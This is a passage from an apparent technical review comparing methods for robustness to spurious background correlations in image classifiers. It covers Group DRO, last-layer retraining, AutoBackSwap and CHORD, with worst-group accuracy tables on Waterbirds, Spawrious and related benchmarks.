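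Upweighting still doesn't help, as with the small networks. Group DRO gained nothing on ResNet-18, but here it gained 7.1 points, with a run-to-run interval of about ±0.5 (computed), and lost almost nothing in-distribution. Its break-even share is about 4% (computed), compared with 51% for PGI on ResNet-18. It is unclear why Group DRO helped when upweighting didn't. In theory, both lose their effect once a network fits every training image, and a difference in tuning could explain the gap.

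The experiment did not include PGI. The most similar method in the table is invariant risk minimisation, which also penalises differences between groups. Its gain makes it plausible that PGI would also work on a pretrained network. Group labels still matter, since both methods with inferred groups did worse than ERM.

### Waterbirds results and their spread

Roburin and colleagues ran the same methods on Waterbirds with the same pretrained ResNet-50. Upweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 65.0% to 74.4%, and Group DRO raised it to 83.9%. Upweighting thus gained 9.4 points (computed) on Waterbirds but nothing on COCO-on-Places. This difference would be expected if upweighting's success depends on direct counterexamples in the training set.

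Neither upweighting nor Group DRO lowered in-distribution accuracy much. Average accuracy was 97.3% for ERM, 97.4% for upweighting and 96.8% for Group DRO. These averages can be used as a measure of in-distribution accuracy if they weight each group by its share of the training set, a common practice on Waterbirds that *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes. Not every paper does this, and *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* gives an average of only 84.1% for ERM with the same architecture.

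For spectral decoupling, the main Waterbirds result is still the gain of nearly 10 points over ERM that Puli and colleagues found. It would be a mistake to rank that gain against the ones above, because scores for the same method vary widely between papers. Mehta (2025), in *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent?*, for example, reports much lower scores than others for Group DRO and for last-layer retraining, a method explained below. All of these worst-group accuracies are for ResNet-50:

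| Study | ERM | Group upweighting | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | not tested |
| Roburin and colleagues | 65.0% | 74.4% | 83.9% | not tested |
| Roder and Schweighofer | 74.9% | not tested | 82.2% | 90.7% |
| Mehta | 62.3% | not tested | 73.8% | 75.2% |

The scores for Group DRO differ by 17.6 points (computed), more than its gain over ERM in two of the four studies. Weight decay and early stopping probably explain much of the difference. LaBonte and colleagues found that class balancing and the length of training also matter.

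Even a reliable ranking of methods on Waterbirds might not hold on other datasets. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared the worst-group accuracies of many methods across datasets, using results that Yang and colleagues published in 2023. Scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated, and scores on Waterbirds and NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different contexts, were negatively correlated. The spread between methods was similar on Waterbirds and NICO++, so the disagreement can't be explained by one of them having become too easy.

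### Two shortcuts at once in UrbanCars

According to *MAVias* (2024), 95% of the cars in UrbanCars have a background that matches their body type, urban or rural. A nearby object, such as a traffic light beside an urban car or a cow beside a rural car, provides a second shortcut. Suppressing the background can make the network rely more on that object.

Suppose that, for a city car, the body adds 2 to the margin, a city street adds 3 and a traffic light adds 2.5. A country background or a cow subtracts the same amount. The table gives the margin before and after a method removes the background's effect (all values computed):

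| City car with | Before | Background suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| City street, traffic light | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Country road, traffic light | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| City street, cow | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The network previously classified the city car beside a cow correctly because the street influenced its prediction more than the cow did. Without the street's influence, it misclassifies this car, even though the cow's influence has not changed.

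Training can also increase the influence of the nearby object. On the most common images, the margin falls from 7.5 to 4.5, which makes the cross-entropy gradient about 20 times larger (computed). That gradient strengthens every feature that still predicts the label, and a traffic light may be easier to learn than the shape of a car. In gradient starvation terms, the background feature had suppressed learning of the nearby object, and removing that feature lets the network learn the object.

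Group labels for the background alone don't prevent this. If the two shortcuts vary independently, the nearby object matches the car in 95% of the images in both background groups, the same problem as the patch in Patched-Colored MNIST. Labels for both shortcuts would help, but the background and the nearby object would both mismatch the car in only 0.25% of the images (computed), so upweighting would depend on very few images. Spectral decoupling needs no labels, but it doesn't distinguish between a car and a traffic light, so it could strengthen whichever one gradient starvation was suppressing.

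### Features and the last layer

A network can fail on unusual backgrounds because its features describe the object poorly, or because its last layer gives too much weight to features that describe the background. Only the first problem requires better features to fix.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed a remedy for the second in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). They train the whole network with ERM, freeze the feature extractor $f_\theta$, and fit a new last layer $w$ on a set $B$ in which all the groups have the same size:

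$$\min_w \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B} \ell\left(w^\top f_\theta(x),\, y\right)$$

In this balanced set, water no longer predicts a waterbird, so using it would do little to improve the new layer's predictions. The method needs group labels for the balanced set but not for the rest of the training data.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the same procedure to measure feature quality. They retrained the last layers of networks trained by ERM and of networks trained with specialised group robustness methods. The ERM features were highly competitive, and the choice of architecture and pretraining strongly affected feature quality.

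This suggests that much of a training-time method's gain on a benchmark like Waterbirds may come from a better last layer, and retraining only that layer takes less compute. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) reports that gradient descent can find very different linear classifiers on the same features, some with higher worst-group accuracy than others.

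PGI's penalty updates only the feature extractor. If the features from ERM are already good enough, PGI is correcting the part of the network that needs it least. Retraining the last layers of an ERM network and a PGI network on the same balanced images would show how much PGI improves the features. The result could well differ between Waterbirds and COCO-on-Places, where a small network trained from scratch recognises only about half of the objects on unseen backgrounds, because a new last layer can't recover objects that the features don't represent.

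Good worst-group accuracy is also weak evidence that a network has discarded the background. *BiasFlow* (2026) points out that the feature extractor can still encode a misleading attribute even as the output becomes more robust. Last-layer retraining does not change the features, so they encode the background as much as they did before.

### Replacing the backgrounds

Last-layer retraining, group upweighting and Group DRO all need images that break the usual pairing. Roder and Schweighofer instead make such images from the training set, in a method they call AutoBackSwap (June 2026):

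1. A person marks which squares of a 16×16 grid contain the object, in a few hundred images. For Waterbirds this took one person just over four hours for 287 images, about 6% of the training set (computed).
2. A small network learns from these labels to separate object and background in all the other images.
3. An image generator fills the hole that each object leaves in its background.
4. During training, the method rotates, resizes and moves the objects, and pastes them onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

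The method picks a class at random and takes a background from that class's images. It does not need background labels because class and background are closely linked.

They tested it on the full Waterbirds training set and on a version without the 240 minority images. The second version is a strict test of recombined backgrounds, with no waterbird on land and no landbird on water in training. Each class then has only one group, so group upweighting would become class balancing, and PGI would have no minority average to compare. The table gives worst-group accuracy over five runs for a pretrained ResNet-50 and a pretrained vision transformer (ViT):

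| Method | ResNet-50, full | ResNet-50, no minority | ViT, full | ViT, no minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 33.4% | 63.1% | 21.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 80.7% | 20.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% | 87.7% | 20.9% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% | 78.5% | 45.5% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.8% |

Without minority images, last-layer retraining fell from 90.7% to 15.1% on ResNet-50, well below ERM. AutoBackSwap hardly changed on either network. The only other method that did not fall much on ResNet-50 was Chang and colleagues' earlier method, which also edits objects and backgrounds but uses exact outlines for every training image. That method's sharp drop on the transformer may be due to poor settings, because Roder and Schweighofer adapted the ResNet-50 settings by a general rule and did not retune them.

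Overall accuracy with ResNet-50 was 95.0% for AutoBackSwap and 93.6% for ERM on the full training set. This unweighted average can rise even when accuracy on the usual backgrounds falls.

Roder and Schweighofer also tested ResNet-50 on Spawrious. The benchmark has three levels of difficulty for each version, and the table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Method | One-to-one: easy | Medium | Hard | Many-to-many: easy | Medium | Hard |
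|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1% | 34.5% | 71.7% | 81.1% | 50.7% | 51.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.9% | 54.9% | 80.1% | 77.6% | 47.3% | 47.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.6% | 45.2% | 64.5% | 75.8% | 49.8% | 39.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 88.9% | 72.5% | 81.4% | 92.6% | 78.0% | 64.3% |

Group DRO improved on ERM at every level of the one-to-one version, by 2.8 to 20.4 points (computed). That version has the same structure as COCO-on-Places, so the result is a second sign that Group DRO does better with a pretrained ResNet-50 than it did with ResNet-18. In the many-to-many version, Group DRO scored below ERM each time, although two of the three differences are within the run-to-run noise. The groups in that version are equal in size and there are no counterexamples, so there is little to gain from changing the weights.

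AutoBackSwap's advantage was greatest where other methods had no useful images to learn from. On Spurious Vehicles, a new synthetic dataset with the many-to-many structure, its worst-group accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 9.5% for ERM and 4.8% for Group DRO.

The quality of the cut-outs matters more than the realism of the new images. Filling the holes with an image's average colour instead of generated scenery lowered scores on Waterbirds by only a few points. Labels that missed parts of the bird lowered them much more, presumably because those parts stayed in the background and still indicated the class. Roder and Schweighofer also warn that the method does not address misleading features of the object itself. In UrbanCars, it might remove both shortcuts if the detector treated the traffic light as background, but they did not test this.

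All of these tests place objects on types of scene already in the training set. Swapping beaches and canyons does not expose a network to waterfalls, so the benefit on new types of background is still unknown.

*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) also works without minority images, and in that setting its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.3%. It uses a small number of image pairs that should receive the same prediction, so the network can learn from them what to ignore. The method also did well when the bird, rather than the background, was the misleading feature.

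Large general-purpose models do not reliably ignore backgrounds either. Without training on Waterbirds, CLIP scored 31.5% in the worst group, and Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, scored 70.6% when told to ignore the background. The category names may partly explain CLIP's low score, since people rarely caption a photograph "landbird". On Spawrious, where the classes are common dog breeds, CLIP beat AutoBackSwap on the medium and hard levels of the many-to-many version.

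### Finding minority images with several networks

*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHORD, which retrains only the last layer of an ERM-trained network and doesn't use group labels. CHORD looks for likely minority images with the help of other pretrained networks, which may separate unusual backgrounds more clearly than the network being corrected.

For each network, CHORD computes the average features of every class. An image is an outlier if its features are closer to another class's average than to its own class's average. CHORD then rescales the original network's features to reduce the difference between outliers and other images. If an outlier of the original network moves back to its own class, CHORD treats it as a likely minority image and shows it more often while training the new last layer.

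The outlier rule comes from an earlier method by the same group, in Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Let Samples Speak*. It depends on the background being a strong feature. In their simplified model, an image has the features $(Ba, y)$, where $y = \pm 1$ is the object, $a = \pm 1$ is the background and $B$ is the background's strength. If the two agree with probability $\rho$, the average for class $y$ is $((2\rho - 1)By,\; y)$. An image with an unusual background ($a = -y$) is closer to the other class's average when

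$$(2\rho - 1)B^2 > 1$$

$B$ must be above 1.05 with 95% agreement, as in Waterbirds, and above 1.29 with 80% agreement (both computed). A weaker background can still cause mistakes without producing any outliers.

CHORD improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with both architectures:

| Network | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | CHORD, average | CHORD, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97.3% | 72.6% | 95.5% | 93.1% |
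| ViT-B/16 | 92.9% | 79.0% | 96.6% | 89.4% |

The gains are 20.5 points on ResNet-50 and 10.5 on ViT-B/16 (computed). The ResNet-50 score is slightly above the 92.9% quoted for last-layer retraining with group labels. Its standard deviation of 0.44 points was measured by repeatedly training only the last layer on one fixed set of features, so the uncertainty with new ERM networks would probably be larger.

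CHORD also benefits from its data, because it finds the minority images and retrains the last layer on the Waterbirds validation set, where each kind of bird is equally common on land and on water. It uses no group labels, but it gets far more counterexamples than the training set contains. Ahmed and colleagues avoided the equivalent on COCO-on-Places, which would be training on validation images of boats in canyons. The Waterbirds result therefore doesn't show how CHORD would perform if counterexamples were rare or missing. The test backgrounds are also familiar again.

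The extra networks contribute a modest part of the gain, at least on CelebA. There, ERM scored 47.2% in the worst group, CHORD with only the original network's features scored 84.3%, and the full method scored 89.1%.

It is unclear whether a transformer is more robust than ResNet-50 to begin with. With ERM on Waterbirds, the transformer had higher worst-group accuracy than ResNet-50 in the CHORD experiments (79.0% against 72.6%) but lower in those of Roder and Schweighofer (63.1% against 74.9%). The latter score varied by 10.4 points between runs. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports 87.7% for ResNet-18, 89.0% for ResNet-50 and 93.6% for ViT-H-14 with its own debiasing method. But ViT-H-14 is far larger than either ResNet, so its lead could be due to size or architecture.
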